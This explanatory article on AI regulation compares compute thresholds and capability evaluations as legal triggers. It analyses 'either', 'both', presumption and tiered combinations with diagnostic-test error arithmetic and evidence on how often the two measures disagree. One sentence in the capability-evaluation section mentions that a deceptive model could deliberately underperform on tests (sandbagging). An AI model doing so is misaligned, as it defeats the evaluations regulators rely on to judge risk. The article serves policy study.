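# Combining compute and capability triggers in AI regulation

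## What are compute and capability triggers, and why combine them?

In AI regulation, a trigger is a condition that, once met, places a model or its developer under a legal duty. The duty might be to tell the government about a planned model, test it for dangerous skills before release, or guard it against theft. Lawmakers do not want to impose such duties on every AI product, since most products, such as spam filters and programs that sort holiday photographs, could not do enough harm to justify the burden. They need a property that they can write into a statute and that identifies the few models of concern.

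Lawmakers have mostly looked at two properties of AI models, training compute and capability. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Capability is what the finished model can do, as far as tests can show. A law can use either property alone or combine them in several ways, with quite different results.

### Training compute

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer feeds it a mass of text or other data, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model does better on the next piece. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions. One such operation is a FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs in the training run. These totals are so large that laws express them as powers of ten, such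 as 10^26, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

FLOP (an amount) is easy to confuse with FLOP/s (a speed). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres. An A100 can carry out 312 trillion operations per second, so running one for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, ten thousand A100s would need about a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice, because no chip sustains its top speed. They estimate that a 10^26 run costs roughly $70 million and a 10^25 run $7 million. These estimates cover only rented hardware for the final training run, at an hourly rate that Heim and Koessler call optimistic.

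A count of training compute depends on which stages of training it includes. Developers first pre-train a model in a long run on general data, then refine it with fine-tuning and similar methods. These refinements can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, yet in 2024 fine-tuning usually took around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case among general models that Heim and Koessler knew of. They would count only pre-training, because research on how models improve with scale has measured pre-training, and because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so recounting each time would be a heavy burden. They also argue that the later stages add little to the total, which would no longer hold if those stages came to use much more compute.

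Some laws use compute alone to determine whether they apply. California's SB 53 is one example, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) puts its threshold at 10^26.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a marking scheme, which anyone can run on different models to compare them. MMLU, for example, is a well-known benchmark of general knowledge. Red-teaming is less structured and goes deeper. Experts in a field such as computer security or virology spend time with the model, trying to get dangerous help or behaviour out of it. Evaluations for regulators tend to test for specific dangers, such as whether a model can find and exploit software flaws without human help.

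Capability triggers appeal to lawmakers because society has reason to worry about what a model can do, not about computation itself. But test results depend a good deal on the tester. Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot, and a model may do much better after fine-tuning or with extra software than it did when tested. Specialists also disagree about which tests are adequate, and mathematics alone has several competing benchmarks.

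### How the two measures compare

Heim and Koessler graded eleven possible metrics on features a regulator would care about. The table gives their grades for training compute and capability evaluations. They call the result a first-pass ranking, and the grades are based on their own judgement rather than measurement.

| Feature | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
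| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Known before training | Yes | No |
| Known before release | Yes | Yes |
| Outsiders can verify it | High | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high |
| Need for updates | Medium | Medium |

Compute gets only "medium" for risk because it is connected to risk indirectly, in three steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, which is the size of its errors on the data, in fairly regular patterns that researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, but unevenly. On some tasks performance got worse for a while as models grew, and some skills seem to appear suddenly. Greater capability tends to go with greater risk, but that depends on who wants to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is "only a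 very crude proxy for risk". The relationship also changes over time, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year.

Compute has practical advantages that capability tests lack. A developer who needs tens of thousands of chips works out the size of the training run before renting or buying them, so legal duties can begin before training does, and the developer can have protection against theft in place during training. The chip supplier can confirm how much computing it sold without seeing the model or its data. With the same training methods, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold ends up with a weaker model, whereas one who arranges a poor benchmark score keeps the model at full strength. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out university groups and small firms.

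Capability evaluations are graded only half a step higher than compute on risk, because a capability does not necessarily lead to harm. Their main defect is that nobody can test a model before it exists, and Heim and Koessler judged forecasts of capability highly unreliable. It is also hard to prove that a model lacks a skill, because other testers or methods might reveal one that a test missed. Companies can choose favourable tests, and a company or even a deceptive model can lower the results on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

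Some of this is probably out of date. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024, when the first paper on evaluating dangerous capabilities was, by their account, about a year old, and testers have had time to improve since. They also thought regulators lacked the expertise for outside verification, which is still weak in the United States. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026) describes a federal testing centre that has no permanent leader, gets $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget), and has published no research since it stopped releasing its results.

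A single better metric might avoid the choice between compute and capability triggers. One candidate is effective compute, which expresses a model's performance as the amount of compute that older methods would have needed to reach it. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now because there is no agreement on which measure of performance to use. A direct estimate of risk would be the ideal metric. It is rated "high" for correlation with risk but "low" for ease of measurement, because there is little history of harm from such models on which to base an estimate.

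The two usable measures that remain have different weaknesses, which is the reason to combine them. Heim and Koessler would use compute, which can be measured cheaply and early, as a first filter to determine who must report and test. The test results would then be the basis for deciding which costly safeguards a model needs. Regulators in other fields already work this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency carries out a full assessment of a contaminant only if it exceeds some concentration, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

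### A capability trigger on its own

US federal policy has tried compute and capability measures separately. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later repealed, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data). President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has no compute threshold.

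The June order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold at which a model should become a "covered frontier model". The tests do not cover skill in biology or chemistry. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director and other officials. The wording does not make it quite clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model is covered, which is known as designation, but either decision would be based on the secret tests. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards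 and Technology.

The order has the form of a trigger, but designation creates no legal duty for the developer. The order provides for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to other "trusted partners", and help to choose those partners. A separate clause states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

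Critics doubt that it works as written. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank that opposes the administration on many other issues, describes what happened next. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request, and the administration did not approve a broad launch until July. These events are good evidence that developers cannot easily refuse the government, but weaker evidence about the trigger, because they came before the framework was finished and the action against Anthropic used export-control powers.

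It is not publicly known whether a threshold has been set. The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026, and two days later a White House official confirmed that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* relayed a Politico report that reviewers would look only at top-tier American models and exempt cheaper ones, which is at most a hint of where the threshold lies. Some reviewing has taken place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains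 hidden*. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the government declined to produce them despite a September agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small site's account of the government's index, lists a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July among the withheld records. The document's title suggests that officials have some working idea of a covered model, but it does not show whether they rely on a test score or case-by-case judgement. As of early December 2026, no public document confirms that a threshold exists.

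A developer without access to the classified benchmarks therefore cannot tell in advance whether a model is covered, and has to ask the government. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that the government can keep the tests secret and still disclose who must take them. She notes that export rules have published plain limits for decades, such as key lengths for encryption and processor speeds for hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes a public screen, based on compute or capability, to determine which models must take the classified benchmarks. If the screen used compute, the system would combine compute and capability measures.

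### Four ways to combine them

A hypothetical law sets a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and a capability threshold of 60 points out of 100 on an official hacking test. The test and the models below are invented.

Under an "either" trigger, the law covers a model that meets the compute threshold or the capability threshold. Kestrel was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, well below the compute threshold, but the law covers it because it scores 72 on the hacking test.

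A "both" trigger covers a model only if it meets the compute test and the capability test. Osprey was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and scores 35, so its developer has no obligations under this trigger.

A rebuttable presumption treats a model above the compute line as covered unless its developer shows it should not be (the EU AI Act contains a version of this). Heron, at 2 × 10^26 operations, is covered from the moment it crosses the line. Its developer can submit Heron's score of 20 and other evidence to the authority, but the duties end only if the authority accepts the case.

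A tiered scheme uses compute to determine which models are covered and evaluation results to determine how strict their developers' duties are. The compute threshold is a compute floor, a level below which nobody examines a model further. Plover has the same figures as Osprey, 2 × 10^26 operations and a score of 35, but under this scheme its developer must notify the authority and keep testing. If Plover scored 72, its developer would also have to protect the model against theft and put safeguards in place before release.

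## Which errors does each combination admit?

The invented law covers Kestrel, a smaller model with a high hacking score, under an "either" trigger and leaves out Osprey, a large model with a low score, under a "both" trigger. Whether those results are good depends on how dangerous the two models are, which neither an operation count nor a test score can establish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert report for the state's governor, describes useful thresholds as compromises between the property that ought to bring scrutiny and what a regulator can measure, so any such threshold will misclassify some models.

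A missed model, or false negative, is one that the rule should cover but does not. A needlessly caught model, or false positive, is one that the rule covers although it poses no risk of the kind the rule targets. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, applies the terms "false negative" and "false positive" to thresholds that trigger audits, where a false negative can also be a system whose audit is too weak for the danger it poses. People differ on which error they would rather accept, and the answer may depend on the duty.

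A compute threshold alone makes both errors. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes that such a threshold may leave out small models with harmful capabilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones. The brief leaves open how different thresholds might work together. Doctors often have two imperfect tests for one disease, so medical statisticians have studied a similar problem for decades, and their arithmetic also applies to combining compute and capability triggers.

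### Four kinds of model

Two thresholds sort models into four kinds. The table shows what each structure does with them.

| Compute | Capability score | "Either" | "Both" | Rebuttable presumption | Tiered scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Covered | Covered | Covered; a rebuttal should fail | Covered, heavy duties |
| High | Low | Covered | Not covered | Covered until a rebuttal succeeds | Covered, light duties |
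| Low | High | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Low | Low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Only the "either" trigger covers a model with low compute and a high score. The other three structures differ only in how they treat high-compute models with low scores.

"High" and "low" here describe a model's position relative to the thresholds, not whether it is dangerous. A dangerous model can score low because the test was poor, and a harmless one can score high because the test measured the wrong skill. Counting errors also requires knowing how often each test is wrong.

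### The arithmetic of two imperfect tests

Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, set out the medical versions of the two basic rules. If a doctor diagnoses a disease when either test is positive, the rule is "believe the positive". If the doctor requires two positives, it is "believe the negative". The order of testing is a separate choice. In parallel testing every patient takes both tests, while in serial testing the result of one test decides whether the patient takes the other. (Some medical papers use "parallel" to mean the "either" rule and "serial" to mean the "both" rule, which invites confusion.)

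Let d be a test's detection rate, the share of dangerous models it flags, and f its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless models it flags. The subscripts 1 and 2 stand for compute and capability. Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the error rates when the two tests err independently.

| Rule | Share of dangerous models missed | Share of harmless models needlessly caught |
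|---|---|---|
| "Either" | (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ |
| "Both" | 1 − d₁d₂ | f₁f₂ |

An "either" rule misses a dangerous model only if both tests miss it, so its miss rate is the product of the two tests' miss rates, which is small. It also catches every model that either test wrongly flags, so its false-alarm rate is nearly the sum of theirs. Subtracting f₁f₂ avoids counting twice the models that both tests wrongly flag. Under a "both" rule, the false-alarm rates multiply instead, and the rule misses a dangerous model if either test does.

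Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of 200 models are of concern. The compute trigger flags 16 of the 20 (80%) and wrongly flags 18 of the other 180 (10%). Capability testing flags 15 of the 20 (75%) and wrongly flags 9 of the 180 (5%). If the errors are independent, the "either" rule misses 20% × 25% = 5% of the 20, which is one model, and wrongly flags about 26 others (18 + 9, less about one that both tests flag). The "both" rule catches 80% × 75% = 60% of the 20, or 12 models, so it misses 8. It wrongly flags 10% × 5% of the 180, or about one.

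| Rule | Missed, of 20 | Needlessly caught, of 180 | Models of concern among those covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute alone | 4 | 18 | 47% |
| Capability alone | 5 | 9 | 63% |
| "Either" | 1 | 26 | 42% |
| "Both" | 8 | 1 | 93% |

Each combination improves on the single tests in one column of errors and does worse in the other. This does not depend on the numbers. Böttcher and colleagues show that the detection rate of any single test always lies between those of the "both" and "either" rules, and that the false-alarm rate does too, however many tests there are. *Evaluation of the performance of rapid diagnostic tests in point-of-care conditions*, a study of Chagas disease in pregnant women in Colombia, gives an example from real results. When one positive test out of two was enough, pairs of rapid tests found between 92.4% and 98.7% of infections and correctly cleared 97.5% to 99.6% of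 uninfected women. When the researchers required two positives, the pairs found 86.1% to 96.2% and cleared 99.7% to 100%. (They calculated these figures from the individual results and did not try the pairs out as clinic procedures.)

The last column of the table depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If 2 of the 200 were of concern and the tests were as accurate as before, about 6% of the models covered by the "either" rule would be of concern, and about 55% of those covered by the "both" rule. Böttcher and colleagues conclude that requiring two positive tests works well for rare diseases, where most errors are false alarms, and that accepting one works better for common diseases. That advice is based on the number of errors, but a single missed model might do far more harm than dozens of models covered needlessly.

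The same arithmetic applies to a third condition, such as a minimum number of users. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives the general formulas, which show that each added condition that a case must meet lowers the detection rate, reduces false alarms and adds to the cost of testing. If a third condition in the example had an 80% detection rate, a rule requiring all three would find fewer than 10 of the 20 models.

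### Presumptions and tiers

A rebuttable presumption initially covers the 34 models above the compute threshold, of which 16 are of concern and 18 are harmless. About 4 of the 16 and 17 of the 18 have low capability scores, which their developers can present to the authority as evidence. If no rebuttal succeeds, the rule misses the 4 models of concern below the threshold and catches 18 harmless ones, the same as a compute trigger alone. If all of these developers succeed, it misses 8 and catches 1 harmless model, the same as a rule that requires both triggers. If half succeed in each group, it misses 6 and catches about 9 harmless ones.

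The authority might do better than this if it looks at more than the score. A perfect reviewer would release the 17 harmless models and keep the 4 dangerous ones. The total would then be one needless catch and 4 missed models, which are the dangerous models below the compute threshold that the reviewer never sees. No fixed rule in the example does as well on both counts. A poor reviewer could release the dangerous models and keep the harmless ones, so the error rate of a presumption depends on the quality of the review as much as on the two tests.

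A tiered scheme makes different errors at each level of duty. Its light duties, such as notification and testing, apply to all 34 models above the compute floor, so they miss 4 dangerous models and needlessly catch 18 others. Its heavy duties apply only to models above the floor that also have high scores, so they miss 8 dangerous models and needlessly catch about one other. Four of these 8 get only light duties, which *Frontier AI Auditing* would count as too little scrutiny. But their developers still have to report and keep testing, so a later evaluation can correct the mistake. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute thresholds to trigger light duties like these, as Heim and Koessler do.

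### When the tests make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume independence, meaning the capability test catches the same share of dangerous models among those the compute trigger missed as among those it caught. If small dangerous models also tend to score low on the capability test, adding that test catches fewer of the missed models than calculated. The errors can also be negatively correlated, with each test tending to catch the models the other misses.

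The number of errors each combination makes depends on how much the two triggers' errors overlap, and the limits are full overlap and no overlap. Compute misses 4 dangerous models and capability testing misses 5. If the 4 are all among the 5, an "either" rule misses 4 and a "both" rule misses 5. If no model is missed by both triggers, the "either" rule misses none and the "both" rule misses all 9. Compute wrongly flags 18 harmless models and capability testing wrongly flags 9. If the 9 are all among the 18, the "either" rule wrongly flags 18 and the "both" rule 9. If there is no overlap, the "either" rule wrongly flags 27 and the "both" rule none.

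| Rule | Missed: independent | Missed: moderate correlation | Missed: limits | Needlessly caught: independent | Needlessly caught: moderate correlation | Needlessly caught: limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Either" | 1 | 3 | 0 to 4 | 26 | 20 | 18 to 27 |
| "Both" | 8 | 6 | 5 to 9 | 1 | 7 | 0 to 9 |

"Moderate correlation" means a correlation coefficient of 0.5 between the two tests' results, separately among dangerous models and among harmless ones. The limits are Boole–Fréchet bounds, and Böttcher and colleagues note that nobody can narrow them knowing only how each test performs by itself. Two of them are useful rules of thumb, which *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* attributes to the statistician Pepe. The false alarm rate of an "either" rule is never more than the sum of the two tests' false alarm rates, and the detection rate of a "both"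 rule is never less than the sum of their detection rates minus one.

In every column that gives a single figure, the misses of the two rules add up to 9 and the needless catches to 27. Correlation shifts errors between the rules without changing these totals. In the formulas in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a sheep disease, the term for shared misses (a covariance) is added to one rule's miss rate and subtracted from the other's. When tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, an "either" rule misses more of them than if the tests' errors were independent and a "both" rule misses fewer, which narrows the gap between the rules. When tests tend to flag the same harmless models, the "either" rule makes fewer needless catches than it would with independent errors and the "both" rule makes more.

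In medicine the effect can be large. Fanshawe and colleagues studied patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test found 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, a second test should have raised detection from 90% to 99%. Instead, it missed the same cancer, and the number of patients with a false positive rose from 129 to 177. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate, and repeating one test is a worse case than combining two different ones. But different tests can also miss the same cases. Böttcher and colleagues checked nine antibody test kits for Covid-19 and found that pairs of kits both detected an infection about 40% more often, on average, than independence would predict.

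Both triggers are likely to miss some of the same dangerous AI systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a possible system, trained on specialized data, that has dangerous skills in one area but scores poorly on general benchmarks. Biological design tools might be an example. Heim and Koessler report that these tools generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models. Such a tool would fall below the compute threshold and would not trigger a general capability test or the invented law's hacking test. An "either" rule would catch it only if someone tested its biology skills. The formulas cannot show how often the two measures disagree about actual models, so that has to be measured.

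### How many models need a capability test

Compute costs less to measure than capability, so it makes sense to check it first. Under a "both" rule, a model below the compute threshold is not covered, whatever its capability score, so in the example the authority needs to test only the 34 models above the threshold. Under an "either" rule, those 34 are already covered, and the authority needs to test the other 166.

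Böttcher and colleagues show that serial testing produces the same errors as putting every case through both tests, but uses fewer tests. By their formula, if compute is as accurate as in the example, a "both" rule needs fewer capability tests than an "either" rule unless more than 57% of all models are of concern. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on neglected tropical diseases, notes that a more expensive and laborious test can be used second when only people who test positive on the first test take it.

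Under the "either" rule, testing the 166 models below the compute threshold finds 3 of the 4 dangerous models that compute missed, about one for every 55 tests, but also catches 8 more harmless ones. Under the "both" rule, testing the 34 models above the threshold releases 17 harmless models, but also 4 dangerous ones. In reality, far more than 166 models fall below any high compute threshold. An "either" law that did not require tests below the threshold would work less well than the formula suggests. If developers tested a random third of the models below it, the rule would miss 3 dangerous models instead of 1.

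Serial testing also limits how much a better capability test could help. Even a flawless test would leave a "both" rule with 4 missed models, because nobody would test models below the compute threshold. Under an "either" rule, the same test would eliminate the misses, but the rule would still cover the 18 harmless models above the compute threshold.

The rules also differ in what the regulator learns. Nobody has a list of the 20 models of concern, so the regulator has to estimate error rates from whatever evidence the law produces. A "both" rule produces no test results for models below the compute threshold, where some of its misses are. Fanshawe and colleagues warn that estimates are generally biased if the analyst ignores that only some cases took the later test. Medical statisticians can sometimes estimate error rates without knowing who is ill, but they usually need at least three test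 results for each patient. Compute and capability give only two results per model, so agreement between them would not be enough to show how accurate either one is.

### Moving the thresholds

The comparison so far holds the thresholds fixed, but drafters can also move them. Lowering a threshold catches more of the dangerous models but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it has the opposite effect. Moving the thresholds can therefore offset the effect of choosing "either" or "both".

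In the table below, a "both" rule has lower thresholds than before and an "either" rule has higher ones. The detection and false-alarm figures are again invented, and errors are independent.

| Rule | Compute: found / wrongly flagged | Capability: found / wrongly flagged | Missed | Needlessly caught | Capability tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both", lower thresholds | 19 / 54 | 18 / 27 | 3 | 8 | 73 |
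| "Either", higher thresholds | 10 / 3 | 12 / 3 | 4 | 6 | 187 |

The "both" rule now misses fewer dangerous models than the "either" rule and catches more harmless ones. A reader therefore can't tell which of two bills is stricter just from knowing that one uses "and" and the other uses "or". The "either" rule still needs more than twice as many capability tests, though.

A "both" rule with a compute threshold of zero is just a capability trigger, and an "either" rule with a pass mark that no model can reach is just a compute trigger. For thresholds between these extremes, Fanshawe and colleagues describe a search for the values that give a sequence of tests a chosen overall performance. For this search, the analyst needs to know how each test performs at different thresholds and how the second performs given the result of the first. AI regulators are far from having this information, so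 they have to set thresholds by judgement and revise them. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could set the compute threshold about ten times lower as a buffer against future improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. This would bring in more harmless models. The capability test would remove most of them under a "both" rule, but an "either" rule would keep them all.

The effect of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. If better training methods meant that the threshold caught only 8 of the 20 dangerous models instead of 16, the "either" rule would miss 3 models instead of 1, and the "both" rule would miss 14 instead of 8. Falling hardware prices increase the number of harmless models caught, since more of their developers can afford to cross the threshold. If the threshold wrongly flagged 36 models instead of 18, the "either" rule would catch 43 harmless models instead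 of 26, and the "both" rule would catch about 2 instead of 1.

### When the duties begin

The error counts record only whether the law covers a model, so they miss any time the model goes uncovered before the law applies. Developers know a model's compute before training but its test scores only afterwards. If a model exceeds both thresholds, an "either" rule therefore covers it before training, while a "both" rule covers it only once its test scores are known.

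Suppose a developer plans a large run in January, trains from March to July and gets the test results in August. Duties begin in January under an "either" rule that counts planned compute, but not until August under a "both" rule, so a duty to guard the model against theft during training would start after training had ended. In the 200-model example, before any test results arrive, the "either" rule has the same errors as compute alone, with 4 models missed and 18 needlessly caught. The "both" rule covers no models and misses all 20 that should be covered.

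Testing partly trained models would bring the later date forward, although a low score midway through training is weak evidence about the finished model. Böttcher and colleagues note that doctors facing a similar delay, when laboratory results take days, may prefer to run both tests at once despite the extra cost, but this is not possible with an AI model that does not exist yet.

Under a presumption, the developer of a harmless model may take on duties when the model meets the compute trigger and be released from them some months later. Heim and Koessler support this for precautionary measures such as security during training, provided the developer can drop any that turn out to be unnecessary. In a tiered scheme, the light duties begin when the model meets the compute trigger, and the heavy ones begin when the capability test results come in.

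An "either" rule can also cover a small model too late. It applies to such a model only after a test shows a high score, and fine-tuning may raise a low score after release. By then, a duty to put safeguards in place before release would come too late, though a duty to report serious incidents would still be useful.

### What a developer has to stay under

All these counts assume that developers build the same models regardless of the law, but some will try to avoid the duties. A developer escapes an "either" rule only by staying under both thresholds, but can escape a "both" rule by staying under just one. An "either" rule is therefore at least as hard to escape as the harder of its two tests, and a "both" rule is no harder to escape than the easier one.

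If Heim and Koessler are right that capability evaluations are easier to circumvent than compute thresholds, a "both" rule is as easy to circumvent as its capability evaluation, however robust its compute threshold is. In the example, 12 dangerous models exceed both thresholds. If the developers of 3 of them got under one threshold without making their models any safer, the "both" rule would miss 11 dangerous models instead of 8. An "either" rule would still cover those 3 because they would exceed the other threshold.

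Some ways of avoiding a trigger are harmless or even welcome, such as settling for a weaker model or leaving out a dangerous skill. Avoidance is a problem when the model keeps the skill but its test score does not show it.

A presumption makes it harder for a developer to avoid duties through a misleadingly low score, because the duties continue until the authority accepts the developer's case. In a tiered scheme, such a score can reduce the duties from heavy to light but cannot remove them, because the compute floor still applies.

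Under an "either" rule, a developer below the compute threshold has a reason not to run the capability test, because a developer who never runs it has no high score to report. A law can address this by requiring the test, but the requirement then applies to the developers of all 166 models that the compute threshold would have exempted.

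## How often do compute and capability disagree about a model?

Compute and capability disagree about a model when it is above one threshold and below the other, like the invented models Kestrel and Osprey. If this almost never happened, the choice between "either" and "both" rules would hardly matter, because they would cover nearly the same models. Counting the disagreements directly would require a compute figure and a test score for every large model, but developers of the newest models mostly don't disclose their compute figures. The available evidence comes from older or more open models, statistical work on how performance rises with compute, and individual cases.

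### How closely compute tracks capability

*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) collects much of this evidence for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. It covers how well compute predicts loss, average scores over many tasks, and scores on single tasks. Heim, who wrote the similarly titled 2024 paper with Koessler, is one of its four authors.

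Compute predicts loss well. Among the 231 language models plotted in the JRC study, larger training runs go with lower loss, as expected, since pre-training consists of reducing loss. But no law regulates loss for its own sake. Erben and colleagues describe compute's correlation with scores averaged over many tasks as weak, though good enough to predict results on existing benchmarks. They do not consider compute a reliable predictor of performance on a single task.

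GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical word problems, is one example. Models once needed about 34 billion parameters to solve 80% of the problems. Researchers then fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, which is text written by another model. This took about 2% of the compute of the original training and raised the score from 45% to 68%. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Small models like these still seem less flexible than large ones across different subjects, so a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence of how well they would do on others.

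Laws with compute triggers usually aim at particular dangers, such as skill in hacking or biology, which are closer to single tasks than to an average. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes a score that combines nearly 40 benchmarks. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.90 between the index and its individual benchmarks, but the lowest was 0.46. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark is part of the index. The ranking of the leading models also changes with the subject. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

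Epoch AI describes general capability as strongly correlated with training compute and release date, which seems to contradict the JRC study. Part of the difference may come from which models are compared. Across models trained with 10^21 to 10^26 operations, almost any measure of capability will rise with compute. Among models within a factor of ten of a legal threshold, where its exact value matters, differences in data and method have much more influence. Release date also complicates the comparison, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better training methods.

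*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests that compute works better as a rough upper limit on a model's score than as a prediction of it. Among models that had only been pre-trained, larger ones often scored lower than smaller ones. The paper also estimates a high level of performance that developers can reach with a given amount of compute after post-training (fine-tuning and similar refinements), and this level rose much more consistently with compute. Compute and capability can therefore disagree when a high-compute model falls well short of the limit, or when better methods raise the limit and allow a low-compute model to score highly.

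Compute still explains most of the performance of frontier models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes to compute 77% of the performance of the best model from late 2022 to mid-2023, and 88% for the best model from late 2024 to early 2025. Another decomposition in the paper shows the share falling from 75% to 73%, so it is less certain that the share rose than that it is high. In the paper's comparison of smaller, efficient models, better methods raised the score slightly, from 16.6% to 18.0%, even though compute fell. On this evidence, a high compute threshold should catch most of the leading models but miss some of those that follow them using better methods.

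### Small models with high scores

The closest thing to a count of disagreements is a check that Epoch AI ran on its own compute estimates. Epoch keeps a list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and when a developer does not publish enough detail, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to models with known compute and uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. It then takes the median estimate across benchmarks. To test this method, Epoch left out models whose compute was already known and estimated it from their scores.

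| Model | Known compute | Compute implied by scores | Same side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Llama 3, middle size | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3, 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 or 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

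(The largest Llama model has two estimates because Epoch left it out once by itself and once with its whole family.) Two of the six models perform like models above 10^25 although their developers used less compute. Six models are too few to estimate a rate, and the result depends on the threshold. At 10^26, the table would contain no disagreements. The table does show that disagreement is ordinary for models within a factor of two or three of a threshold.

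One cause of larger gaps is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can gain skills that took far more compute to develop than its own training used. Erben and colleagues would count the compute the teacher uses to produce those outputs, but not the compute used to train the teacher, so a student could stay below a threshold that its teacher far exceeded. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates how capability depends on compute, leaves out distilled models because compute from outside the final training run might distort the relationship. That is sensible for its purpose, but the estimate therefore excludes some of the models most likely to depart from it.

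Another cause of disagreement is training for reasoning, which teaches a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers. DeepSeek devoted roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model to post-training to improve reasoning. The largest fine-tuning share Heim and Koessler knew of in 2024 was 14%. Erben and colleagues judge the improvement disproportionately large for the compute used, but warn that this is a single example. They add that they probably would not have expected such a shift a year earlier.

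Some post-training uses too little compute for any compute threshold to register, yet still improves the model. Developers trained Tülu, a 405-billion-parameter model, on pairs of better and worse answers, which raised its average score from 58.2 to 61.2. The JRC study estimates that this took about 5 × 10^20 operations, roughly one part in 80,000 of the original training. The average gain was small, but Erben and colleagues note that such methods can greatly improve particular skills, including ones relevant to serious risks.

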